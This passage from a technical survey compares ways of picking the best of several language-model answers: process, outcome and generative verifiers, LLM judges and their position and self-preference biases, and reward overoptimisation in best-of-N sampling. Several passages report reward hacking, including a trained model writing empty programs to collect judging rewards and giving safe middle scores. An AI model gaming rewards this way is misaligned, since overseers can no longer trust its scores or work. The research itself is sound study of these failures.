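A has the highest minimum because none of its steps scores very low. B has the highest product, partly because it has fewer steps. This effect grows with length. Twenty steps at 0.97 multiply to 0.54, which is less than the 0.59 from five steps at 0.90. The last step's score does not reflect C's doubtful second step.

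The right rule for combining step scores depends on what they estimate. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were, their product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. A Monte Carlo score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. A faultless solution to a hard problem might score 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, because success becomes more likely as the work proceeds. Multiplying these gives 0.35 and penalises the solution for the problem's difficulty, whereas the last score already reflects the earlier steps.

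As this reasoning predicts, Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked better for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and minimum worked better for those trained on human or judge labels. In Lee and colleagues' tests with judge labels, the best and worst of four rules differed by 0.8 to 2.5 points at N = 16. The average was the worst rule for four of the five generating models. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports best-of-8 averages that differ by one point or less between the last score and the product. Developers can try all the rules on saved step scores without running the model again.

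Some process models behave like outcome verifiers. Four of the open models that Zhang and colleagues examined gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

### Generative verifiers

A generative verifier writes out a check of the solution and ends with "Yes" or "No". Lunjun Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Verifiers* (2024). As *GenSelect* (2025) explains, it needs no special output layer, because the score comes from the probabilities of ordinary words:

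score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.20 at the end of its check, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Another sampled check may reach a different conclusion, so the pipeline can average the scores from several checks. For example, scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25 average to 0.70.

To make training examples, Lee and colleagues had QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, check each solution four times. They discarded every check whose verdict disagreed with the known label and trained the verifier to predict the text of the remaining checks token by token. A check that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason still passes this filter.

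The process version gives a verdict on each step and stops at the first error. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains another variant that writes a reason before each step's verdict. *AgentV-RL* (2026) trains a verifier by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 when its verdict is correct and −1 otherwise.

Having a verifier write out its check can greatly improve verification but improve selection less. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tested verifiers on translations of problems into a formal language that a solver can process. The basic generative verifier had an AUROC of 0.956, compared with at most 0.803 for models that score through an added output layer. A retrained version reached 0.961, but when it chose among eight translations in mixed pools, its success rate was 0.64, against 0.58 for a random choice. The AUROC figures combine answers to different problems, which may explain part of the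 contrast.

### Four verifiers on the same pools

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of these types. They trained outcome and process verifiers in two forms, one that outputs scores directly and one that writes out a check of the solution. All four started from the same 14-billion-parameter model and were trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's solutions to MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test covering 14 subjects. A larger Llama model supplied the step labels. The verifiers then chose among 16 candidates from each of five generating models. The process verifier with direct scores rated each candidate by its lowest step score. All figures are percentages.

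| Generating model | Single sample | Majority vote | Outcome, direct | Process, direct | Outcome, written check | Process, written check | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 40.4 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | **65.3** | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | **70.1** | 67.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | **70.0** | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.4 | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | **64.6** | 62.2 | 73.2 |
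| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.9 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | **76.0** | 73.8 | 90.2 |

The outcome verifier that writes out a check performed best for every generating model and recovered between 42% and 59% of the gap to pass@16. However, pass@16 is a generous ceiling on a multiple-choice test. Blind guessing among ten options would produce at least one right answer in 16 attempts 81% of the time, so some of the correct answers it counts are lucky guesses with no sound reasoning for a verifier to recognise.

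The two direct verifiers performed almost equally, although the process verifier had labels for every step. In mathematics, however, Lee and colleagues found that the direct process verifier beat the direct outcome verifier when they used PRM800K's human labels. The written-check versions beat both, with the outcome version slightly ahead. Poor step labels may explain part of this difference between the direct verifiers' results. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human labels, the direct process verifier's performance fell sharply.

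Combining step and outcome labels can also improve accuracy. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) averaged best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 across six generating models and pool sizes from 8 to 128. Adding outcome labels to an existing process model raised its average from 72.1% to 73.4%, and the paper's own method of combining the two kinds of labels reached 74.4%.

### Unfamiliar generators and subjects

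A verifier that works well on one model's answers may add nothing on another's. Lee and colleagues' direct verifiers learned only from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They beat majority vote by about 7 points on that model's answers, but by less than 1 point on the 70-billion-parameter version's. The direct outcome verifier was also slightly less accurate when it scored 16 of the larger model's answers than when it scored eight.

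*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) shows a similar pattern among process models for mathematics. One came from *SCAN* (2025), which cleans errors out of Monte Carlo labels. With 64 candidates per problem on MATH-500, this model raised accuracy over majority vote from 22.8% to 33.6% for a weak 7-billion-parameter model and from 63.2% to 66.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered it from 70.6% to 69.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. Another process model, OmegaPRM, was less accurate than majority vote with all three generators.

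Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in seven open process models from other developers. Choosing among eight answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, these models averaged between 61.6% and 64.9%, below the 66.2% of majority vote. Their own process model of similar size reached 67.6%. It had the advantage of training on solutions from the same family of models as the test answers, but that alone was not enough, since their earlier process models trained on answers from this family also scored below majority vote. At 72 billion parameters, an outcome model averaged 68.9% and a process model 69.3%, so size mattered more here than the type of verifier.

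Changing the subject causes similar problems. When Lee and colleagues trained a separate verifier on each MMLU-Pro subject instead of one on all 14, the verifiers that score answers directly lost much of their accuracy, while those that write checks lost little. On separate medical and legal tests, verifiers trained on MMLU-Pro again did significantly better when they wrote checks than when they scored directly. *ContextPRM* (2025) instead trains a process model on whether each step follows coherently from its context, which depends less on the subject than correctness does. It reports gains outside mathematics.

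### Long solutions

Step-by-step scoring has more chances to go wrong as solutions get longer. If a process verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps and one rejection is enough to fail a solution, it passes 82% of correct ten-step solutions but only 36% of correct fifty-step ones.

Long solutions also contain more mistakes that the model later corrects. Process verifiers are usually trained on the assumption that everything after the first error is wrong, so they may reject a solution that recovered. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions contained a faulty step but reached the right answer. Process verifiers judged these solutions particularly badly in Lee and colleagues' tests, and they did worse with a 7-billion-parameter base model than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, while outcome verifiers did better with the larger model.

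Filtering the training data caused a further problem for written process checks. The filter kept a check only if its verdicts matched the step labels up to the first error, which is harder over many steps. It kept only 28% of the process checks for MMLU-Pro, compared with 51% of the outcome checks, and those it removed were mostly for long solutions. Lee and colleagues raised the share to about 45% by relaxing the filter, but best-of-16 accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, so missing long examples can't be the whole explanation.

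Lee and colleagues also prove that a process verifier's expected squared error, measured on the logarithm of its score, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome verifier's error stays below a fixed limit. The proof is limited evidence for outcome verifiers because it assumes that their error doesn't grow with length. It also multiplies step scores, whereas the experiments with direct scores used the lowest step score. The measurements are mixed. Written process checks gained less over majority vote in subjects with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.61), but direct process scores showed almost no such relationship (−0.06).

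Long solutions can be scored with less computation by using the generating model's own internal activations. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) trained a two-layer network on the activations from 10,000 automatically checked solutions. Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote 64 solutions per problem, and the network's score for each solution set the weight of its vote. On problems from the 2025 HMMT, a mathematics competition for school students, this weighting raised accuracy to 71.7%, from 65.0% with an ordinary majority vote. Across the paper's benchmarks and generating models, the network's scores gave up to 4.2 points higher accuracy than weighting votes with Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter process model, and the network added almost no computation.

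### The inverse reasoning model

Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, builds a verifier from problems that come with final answers but no worked solutions. The method uses an inverse model, which learns to predict the reasoning from the prompt and the answer, whereas an ordinary reasoning model gets only the prompt and writes its reasoning before answering.

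For training data, the ordinary model writes 32 solutions to each prompt, and a program grades their final answers. Korman first tried training the inverse model only to predict the reasoning in correct solutions. It tended to ignore the answer, probably because the reasoning is so much longer. He therefore added a second term that compares correct and wrong solutions to the same prompt:

loss = −log q(reasoning | prompt, answer) + max(1 − (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋), 0)

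q is the probability under the inverse model, and ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the average log-probabilities per token that this model gives to the reasoning in correct and wrong solutions. If ℓ₊ is −0.5 and ℓ₋ is −0.9, the gap is 0.4 and the second term adds 0.6 to the loss. The term is zero once the gap reaches 1.

The inverse model scores each candidate by computing the average log-probability of the candidate's reasoning given its answer. This takes one pass over the text and doesn't require the true answer. The pipeline returns the candidate with the highest average.

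Korman tested the method with Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines four given numbers to reach a target. Each selector chose among 32 candidates, and the figures cover only mixed pools.

| Selector | Countdown (3,483 pools) | GSM8K (472 pools) |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse model | 96.9% | 76.5% |
| Majority vote | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9% | 69.9% |
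| Generating model's own confidence | 75.7% | 63.1% |
| Random choice | 56.1% | 63.8% |

The large gain is on Countdown, where a learned verifier isn't needed because a few lines of code can check whether an expression uses the given numbers and equals the target. That check would choose correctly in every mixed pool. On GSM8K, which has no such check, the difference from majority vote is about five problems, and Korman treats it as noise. He suggests that a Countdown answer, as a full arithmetic expression, reveals much more about the reasoning behind it than a single-number GSM8K answer does.

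The GSM8K total combines two groups of pools, and a different method did better in each. In the 141 pools where correct answers were a minority, the inverse model chose correctly 38.3% of the time and majority vote 19.3%. In the other 331 pools, majority vote chose correctly 99.7% of the time and the inverse model 92.7%. A method that could predict when the vote is reliable might combine these strengths.

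Because each candidate gets its own score, a pipeline can also stop sampling as soon as a score passes a threshold. On Countdown, this gave 96.2% accuracy with about four candidates on average, almost as high as with all 32. On GSM8K, it gave 74.7% with about two candidates, compared with 69.4% for majority vote with early stopping.

Korman didn't compare the inverse model with an ordinary outcome verifier trained on the same graded solutions, so his results don't show whether predicting the reasoning backwards is better than predicting correctness directly. His results also come from one small model on two tasks.

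### Matching the scorer to the answers

If a program can check the answers exactly, as on Countdown, it should do the scoring. If answers have a definite form but no program can tell whether a new one is right, the natural choice is an outcome verifier trained on past problems with known answers. It should be used only if it beats majority vote on answers from the model that will generate the candidates. For long solutions, mixed subjects and small training sets, Lee and colleagues recommend an outcome verifier that writes out its checks. With ten checks per solution, it took 0.057 seconds per candidate, over a hundred times as long as a verifier that gives a score directly. When less computation is available, they recommend a direct outcome verifier for long solutions and a direct process verifier for short ones with reliable step labels.

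Essays, summaries and advice usually have no final answer to grade, so the scorer has to be a preference reward model or a prompted judge. The comparisons above all depend on answers that can be marked right or wrong, so they don't show which scorer would choose the best essay. A developer of an open-ended system needs human comparisons like those of Stiennon and colleagues and Nakano and colleagues. But people may choose a fluent answer over a more accurate one, and a preference model learns to do the same.

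## Using a language model as the judge

A prompted judge needs no training data, so it suits tasks that have no reward model or verifier. The developer still has to decide what to show the judge and how to turn its reply into a choice.

### Two kinds of prompt

The prompt can show one candidate or two. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, used both kinds, and for programming problems their single-candidate prompt amounts to this:

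> Here are a programming problem and a proposed solution. Work through the solution on test inputs, including unusual ones. Explain your reasoning, then rate the solution from 1 (incorrect) to 10 (correct and robust).

The pairwise version shows two candidates in the same prompt:

> Here are a programming problem and two proposed solutions, A and B. Work through both on test inputs, including unusual ones. If both seem correct, prefer the more robust one. Explain your reasoning, then rate each solution from 1 to 10.

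In the pairwise version, the higher rating wins, and equal ratings mean a tie. Two ratings also show how far apart the solutions are, which the letter of the better solution alone would not. Both prompts require the judge to write its reasoning first, so that it can use the checks it has written out when it chooses a rating. For mathematics, the prompts include an instruction to grade only the final answer and give no credit for an elegant method.

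### Why whole-number scores tie

A ten-point scale has few levels, and judges often use only the top ones. Singh and colleagues describe a programming problem on which a judge scoring candidates separately gave 12 of 16 programs a 10. Only four were correct, and the pipeline chose an incorrect one.

Side-by-side ratings can also tie. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tested judges on pairs of agent runs, one successful and one failed, from Terminal-Bench V2, an earlier version of the command-line benchmark. GPT-5.5 rated both runs from 1 to 10 and gave them the same score 10.9% of the time. Whole-number scores from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tied in 26.7% of comparisons, and averaging 16 repeats cut that to 5.5%.

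Some of these ties hide a real difference. Before the judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score token, and a whole-number score keeps only the most likely one. Suppose the scale has five tokens and the judge gives two candidates these invented probabilities:

| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 5 | 4.46 |
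| B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 5 | 4.16 |

Both candidates get a 5, so they tie. The expected score is the sum of each possible score times its probability. For A, this is 0.01 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 + 0.07 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.60 × 5 = 4.46. B's is 4.16, so A wins without another call to the judge.

### Averaging over repeats and criteria

Kwok and colleagues take the expected score and then average it over K repeats and C separate criteria:

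R = (1 / CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g) × φ(v_g)

Here v_g is one of G score tokens, p(v_g) is its probability in that evaluation, and φ(v_g) is the number it stands for. If a second repeat gives candidate A an expected score of 4.20, A's average on that criterion is 4.33. If A averages 3.90 and 4.40 on two other criteria, its final score is 4.21.

The scale has 20 levels, which the judge writes as letters because a two-digit number can take more than one token. For agent runs, the judge answers three questions in separate prompts: whether the run met every requirement, whether its output has the expected form, and whether its logs are free of signs of failure.

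With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, they measured how often the successful run scored higher, using 200 runs from Terminal-Bench V2.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Scale from G = 1 to G = 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 repeat to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| From one criterion to three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

G = 1 presumably means using only the most likely token, since a scale with one level couldn't rank anything. The gains can't be added together, because the experiments overlap. The first two rows probably end at the same setting, with 20 levels and 16 repeats.

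Much of the advantage over whole-number scores also depends on how one counts ties. Kwok and colleagues count a tie as a failure, but a pipeline that breaks ties at random would get half of them right. In their test of GPT-5.5, for example, the model's token probabilities weren't available, so Gemini 2.5 Flash read GPT-5.5's written reasoning about both runs and supplied the score probabilities. With one evaluation per pair, this workaround raised accuracy from 74.9% to 80.1%. But GPT-5.5's own scores tied in 10.9% of pairs, and breaking those ties at random would have raised its accuracy to about 80.4%. Random tie-breaking would have done slightly better than the workaround at every number of repeats they tried.

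In one example, expected scores did recover information that whole-number scores lost. The task in two runs was to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. The successful run waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the outputs, while the failed one made its comparison on an altered copy of the database. Gemini's assessment mentioned the flaw, but in mild terms. Over 100 evaluations on a five-point scale, its whole-number scores favoured the successful run 12 times and tied 88 times. Breaking the ties at random would give 56 correct choices on average. Expected scores gave 69 correct choices on the same scale and 77 on the 20-level scale. Kwok and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

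Expected scores are still worth using when the judge's probabilities are available, because they add no calls.

Kwok and colleagues also used these scores to select complete runs, in a tournament that compares each candidate with a few leading ones. On Terminal-Bench V2, choosing among five GPT-5.5 runs raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.5%, closing 38% of the gap to pass@5. On SWE-bench Verified, choosing among one run from each of three models raised accuracy from an average of 76.1% to 78.2%, closing a quarter of the corresponding gap. The best of the three models scored 76.8% by itself, so running and judging all three solved only seven more of the 500 issues.

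### The case for comparing candidates side by side

Scoring each candidate in its own call works only if the judge applies the same standard every time. If it grades a correct answer more strictly than a wrong one, the wrong one can win. Comparing two candidates side by side needs no common scale, because the judge only has to pick the better one.

An error can also be easier to see next to a correct solution. On the problem where 12 programs got a 10, the pipeline had chosen a program that handled the examples but was too slow for large inputs. In pairwise comparisons, the judge preferred a program with a faster method. On another problem, only one of 16 programs was correct. It got an 8 when scored separately, while a wrong program got a 10, but the correct program won all its pairwise comparisons.

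Singh and colleagues found the same advantage for pairwise comparison across whole benchmarks, with each model judging its own answers. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B reached 66.1% by scoring 16 candidates separately and 73.3% by comparing them in pairs. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the figures were 39.4% and 46.1%. On SWE-bench Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 software issues and saw only the issue and the patches while judging. It resolved 26.3% of the issues with the first patch, 28.3% with separate scoring and 33.3% with pairwise comparison.

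In these tests, pairwise judging used up to three comparisons per candidate, while scoring used one call per candidate. When each method had 64 calls in total, including those that generated the candidates, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on programming with pairwise judging and 33% with scoring. But the scoring method generated 32 candidates and scored each once, while the pairwise method generated 16 and made 48 comparisons, so the test doesn't show how well scoring would do if it rated 16 candidates three times each.

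### What comparison costs and what it can't fix

Comparing every pair among N candidates takes N(N − 1)/2 calls to the judge, or 120 for 16 candidates, while scoring each one separately takes 16. Each comparison also has to fit two candidates into one prompt, which can be difficult when the candidates are long agent runs.

A comparison can't supply knowledge that the judge lacks. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested judges on questions they had answered wrongly. On 66 such questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between a right answer and another model's wrong one. It gave the wrong answer an average probability of 50.5%, no better than a coin toss. A model judging its own mix of right and wrong answers is often better placed, because it has found the right answer at least once. But if it found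 that answer by guessing at facts it doesn't know, comparing the guesses won't show which is true.

### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to prefer the answer shown first, or the one shown second, regardless of quality. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured it in 21 judges by presenting each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first-shown answer half the time, so they measured how far each judge's share of first-shown choices was from one half. A value of 0.192 means that one position wins 69% of verdicts. The table lists five of the judges, with their accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct labels.

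| Judge | Position bias (MT-Bench) | Accuracy (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 80.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 64.5% |

Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several judge models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these models may behave differently in normal use.

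An average bias near zero can hide many individual reversals, so Norman and colleagues also counted how often swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict. The median rate across 16 judges was 9% on MT-Bench, which tests general conversation, and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. This is a problem for selection because candidates from the same model are often close in quality, and the best of them are likely to meet late in a tournament.

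The direction of position bias can change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer shown on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on summaries. In 300 pairs, the model chose the same position in both orders, and in 273 of those it chose the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in 794 of 795 such pairs, although its bias in Norman and colleagues' test was only 0.041. A developer therefore can't correct for position bias with a fixed adjustment taken from someone else's measurements.

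Randomising the order of the candidates stops any one of them from benefiting by always appearing first, and it needs no extra calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends judging each pair in both orders and calling it a tie if the verdicts disagree. This doubles the number of calls but doesn't necessarily make the final choice more accurate.

Suppose a judge picks the correct answer 90% of the time when it comes first and 70% when it comes second. If the order is random, its accuracy is 80%. If it judges both orders and the two verdicts are independent, both are right 63% of the time, both are wrong 3% of the time, and they disagree 34% of the time. If a coin toss settles the disagreements, accuracy is 63 + 17 = 80%, the same as with random order. This holds for any pair of accuracies, because both methods average the two.

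The second call shows which verdicts to trust. When the judge picks the same answer in both orders, its verdict is right 95% of the time in this example. The pipeline can accept those verdicts and make further calls on the other pairs. It can also average the judge's ratings over both orders, so that a large margin in one order outweighs a small one in the other.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over equally good ones from other models. If it raises every score in a pool by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. It therefore matters most when the pool mixes answers from several models, as in Kwok and colleagues' SWE-bench test, or when the pipeline accepts any answer above a fixed score.

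Measurements of self-preference vary widely. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings on Arena Hard, a set of chat prompts, and found differences from −38% to +90%. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge showed some self-preference on medical answers, but the size depended on the judge and the measure. A model may rate its own answers higher because they are better, so raw averages are a poor guide to self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 rated its own answers 1.09 points higher than others' on average, and Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. The paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappears under controls.

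Roytburg and colleagues explain why so much of the measured effect can be false. Earlier studies counted how often a judge chose its own wrong answer over a right one, but a judge that couldn't answer the question may be unable to tell which answer is right. To separate this inability from self-preference, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how the judge's vote changed.

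On the 66 MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-32B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 67.6%, compared with 50.5% for other models' wrong answers, which served as the control. Only the 17.1-point difference is evidence of self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured effect. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so this average may not apply to current judges.

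The usual correction for a judge's bias towards its own answers is to use a judge from a different model family. The judge should not share a family with any model whose answers it compares, because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that are related to them or behave similarly. Developers should also remove any label that identifies which model wrote an answer, since such labels can bias scores in either direction.

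Using a different model as the judge may help even when one model wrote all the candidates. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that judges favour text they find predictable. A model judging its own answers might therefore favour the most typical one, even when it contains a mistake the model often makes.

### Length preference and repeatability

Older judges often preferred longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference among 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. But they used only one pairwise prompt, and a correlation across all pairs can miss a preference that affects the verdict only when two answers are equally good. Researchers often control for length by limiting it, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) did when measuring self-preference. In a selection pipeline,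 a developer can limit the length of the generated answers and check whether the judge is less accurate when the correct answer is shorter.

Judges can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. Norman and colleagues repeated each evaluation three to five times at temperature zero. Agreement between repeats, on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts, averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench. They cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero but as little as 70% at temperature one. Users who can't set the temperature may therefore see more variation.

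Averaging several evaluations reduces this random variation but not a consistent bias. Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability of 0.992 and the largest position bias of the 21 judges. Repeating the same prompt would mostly reproduce its bias, so repeats should alternate the order of the candidates.

### When a model can judge its own answers

A model can improve its results by judging its own answers if it recognises correct ones more reliably than it produces them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this as the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the answers the judge keeps minus the accuracy of all the answers. In the earlier pass/fail example, 30% of all answers and 66% of the accepted ones were correct, so a model that judged its own answers as well as that verifier would have a gap of 36 percentage points.

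They also defined a relative gap, which divides by the distance to perfect accuracy on each prompt rather than to pass@N. In this example, the relative gap is 36/70, or 0.51.

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had each model judge its own. With nearly every judging method, the smallest models had no positive gap on mathematics, even though they solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the relative gap grew with pre-training compute when the judge explained its reasoning before giving a score. The gap was wider with a stronger judge and narrower with a stronger generating model.

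Most of the models gained nothing on questions that required recalling facts, probably because a model can check arithmetic by redoing it another way but can check a remembered fact only against the same memory that produced the answer.

Small models have since become better judges of their own work. In 2024, Llama-2 7B showed almost no gap on mathematics, but in Singh and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with four billion parameters, gained from judging its own programs. The remaining losses are large, as in Buvanesh and colleagues' tests.

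Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and judge pairs of them at the same time. When it judges, the model rates each program from 0 to 1, and running tests gives the true value, 0 or 1. The reward for a rating v of a program with true value y is

reward = 1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise

averaged over the two programs. Rating a correct program 0.9 earns 0.9, while rating it 0.5 earns nothing. Without the cutoff, the model learned to give every program a safe middle score. A second problem arose when both programs in a pair were wrong. The model could earn judging rewards by writing empty programs, which are easy to recognise as wrong, so Singh and colleagues trained it only on pairs with at least one correct program.

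With 16 candidates per problem, the resulting model reached 53.9% on a set of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 47.4% for a model trained in the same way to score programs separately. Training the model to judge also improved the programs it wrote, with single-sample accuracy 2.7 to 8.7 points higher on three benchmarks than that of a model trained only to write programs.

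## Setting the pool size when the scorer is imperfect

A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer, but also a wrong answer that the scorer badly overrates. Beyond some pool size, accuracy can therefore fall while the winning score keeps rising. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation or reward hacking.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that the risk of hitting a rare scoring flaw depends on how often the model writes answers that trigger it and on how many samples the pipeline draws. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, 39% are wrong and recognised as wrong by the scorer, and 1% are wrong but get the top score. Selection from N samples succeeds if they include at least one correct answer and no overrated one, which happens with probability 0.99^N − 0.39^N.

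| N | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@N | 60.0% | 84.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy after selection | 60.0% | 82.8% | 94.2% | 92.2% | 72.5% | 27.6% |

Five candidates are best here. With a pass/fail verifier, accuracy would level off instead of declining.

### Measuring the decline with a gold reward model

Cobbe and colleagues had already seen accuracy fall when they sampled more than 400 solutions per problem. Measuring such a decline for open-ended answers would take a huge number of human judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models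 with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used best-of-N to choose answers by proxy score and scored the chosen answers with the gold model.

They measured the strength of selection by KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of returned answers has moved from that of single samples. It is the average, over returned answers, of the logarithm of each answer's chance of being returned divided by its chance as a single sample. For a candidate at score percentile u, that ratio is N × u^(N−1), as in the covariance formula. Averaging its natural logarithm over the winners gives

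KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The formula is exact if no two answers can have the same score, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that it is an upper bound in general. If a model only ever gives two answers, each half the time, the true value can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the pipeline draws.

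With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score of the chosen answers, measured from that of a single sample, followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the gain erodes. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.90 at N = 16, peaks at 1.00 near N = 147 and falls to 0.66 at N = 60,000. Sixteen candidates would thus provide 90% of the largest possible gain with about a ninth as many candidates as the peak requires. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from data up to N = 1,000 and then found that it also fit data up to N = 60,000.

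Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A generating model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the better generator didn't need a very different pool size in this experiment.

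Random scoring noise alone doesn't explain the decline. If quality is normally distributed and the score adds independent normal noise, an answer that scores one point higher is better on average by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, that is half a point. Selection then raises quality less than it raises scores, but more selection never lowers expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to unusual answers, where patterns from the training data no longer hold. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

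### Later measurements

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and tested pools of up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts. More preference data raised the gain at the best pool size, but slowly, roughly as √log M. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost equally well, but curves proportional to √M or M fitted much worse.

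Their theory explains why both the data and the pool size matter. For normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, they prove that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. At N = 16, the K term limits the gain to 1.92 standard deviations, while a perfect scorer would actually gain 1.77. If the data term is the smaller one, a larger pool can't raise the bound, and only more comparisons can. Aouad and colleagues found each best pool size by looking at the gold scores on the test prompts. Their results therefore show what a well-chosen N can achieve, but a developer would still need labels to find that N. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold model in place of people.

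Declines in average accuracy seem uncommon when answers are graded with real labels of right and wrong. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. The few declines were all in programming.

They also tested four reward models on pools of 256 answers to mathematics problems and found no statistically clear decline in accuracy when the models were given both question and answer. When they gave the reward model Tulu only the answer, its best pool size on MATH-500 fell from 64 to 4, and accuracy at 256 was 6 points below the peak. There was no clear decline when they masked the question but kept the normal input format. The change of format may therefore have done more harm than the missing question, so developers should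 use the format the reward model was trained on.

The average can rise while results on some prompts get worse. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that sampling 75 candidates instead of one gave more safe completions across all 60 cases, but that the rate in one group of cases fell from 82% to 70% as the pool grew from 30 to 75 candidates.

### The contest between the two highest scores

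Yano and colleagues explain these differences by comparing the highest score among the correct answers with the highest score among the wrong ones. A pool of N answers contains about Np correct ones and N(1 − p) wrong ones, where p is the chance that a sample is correct.

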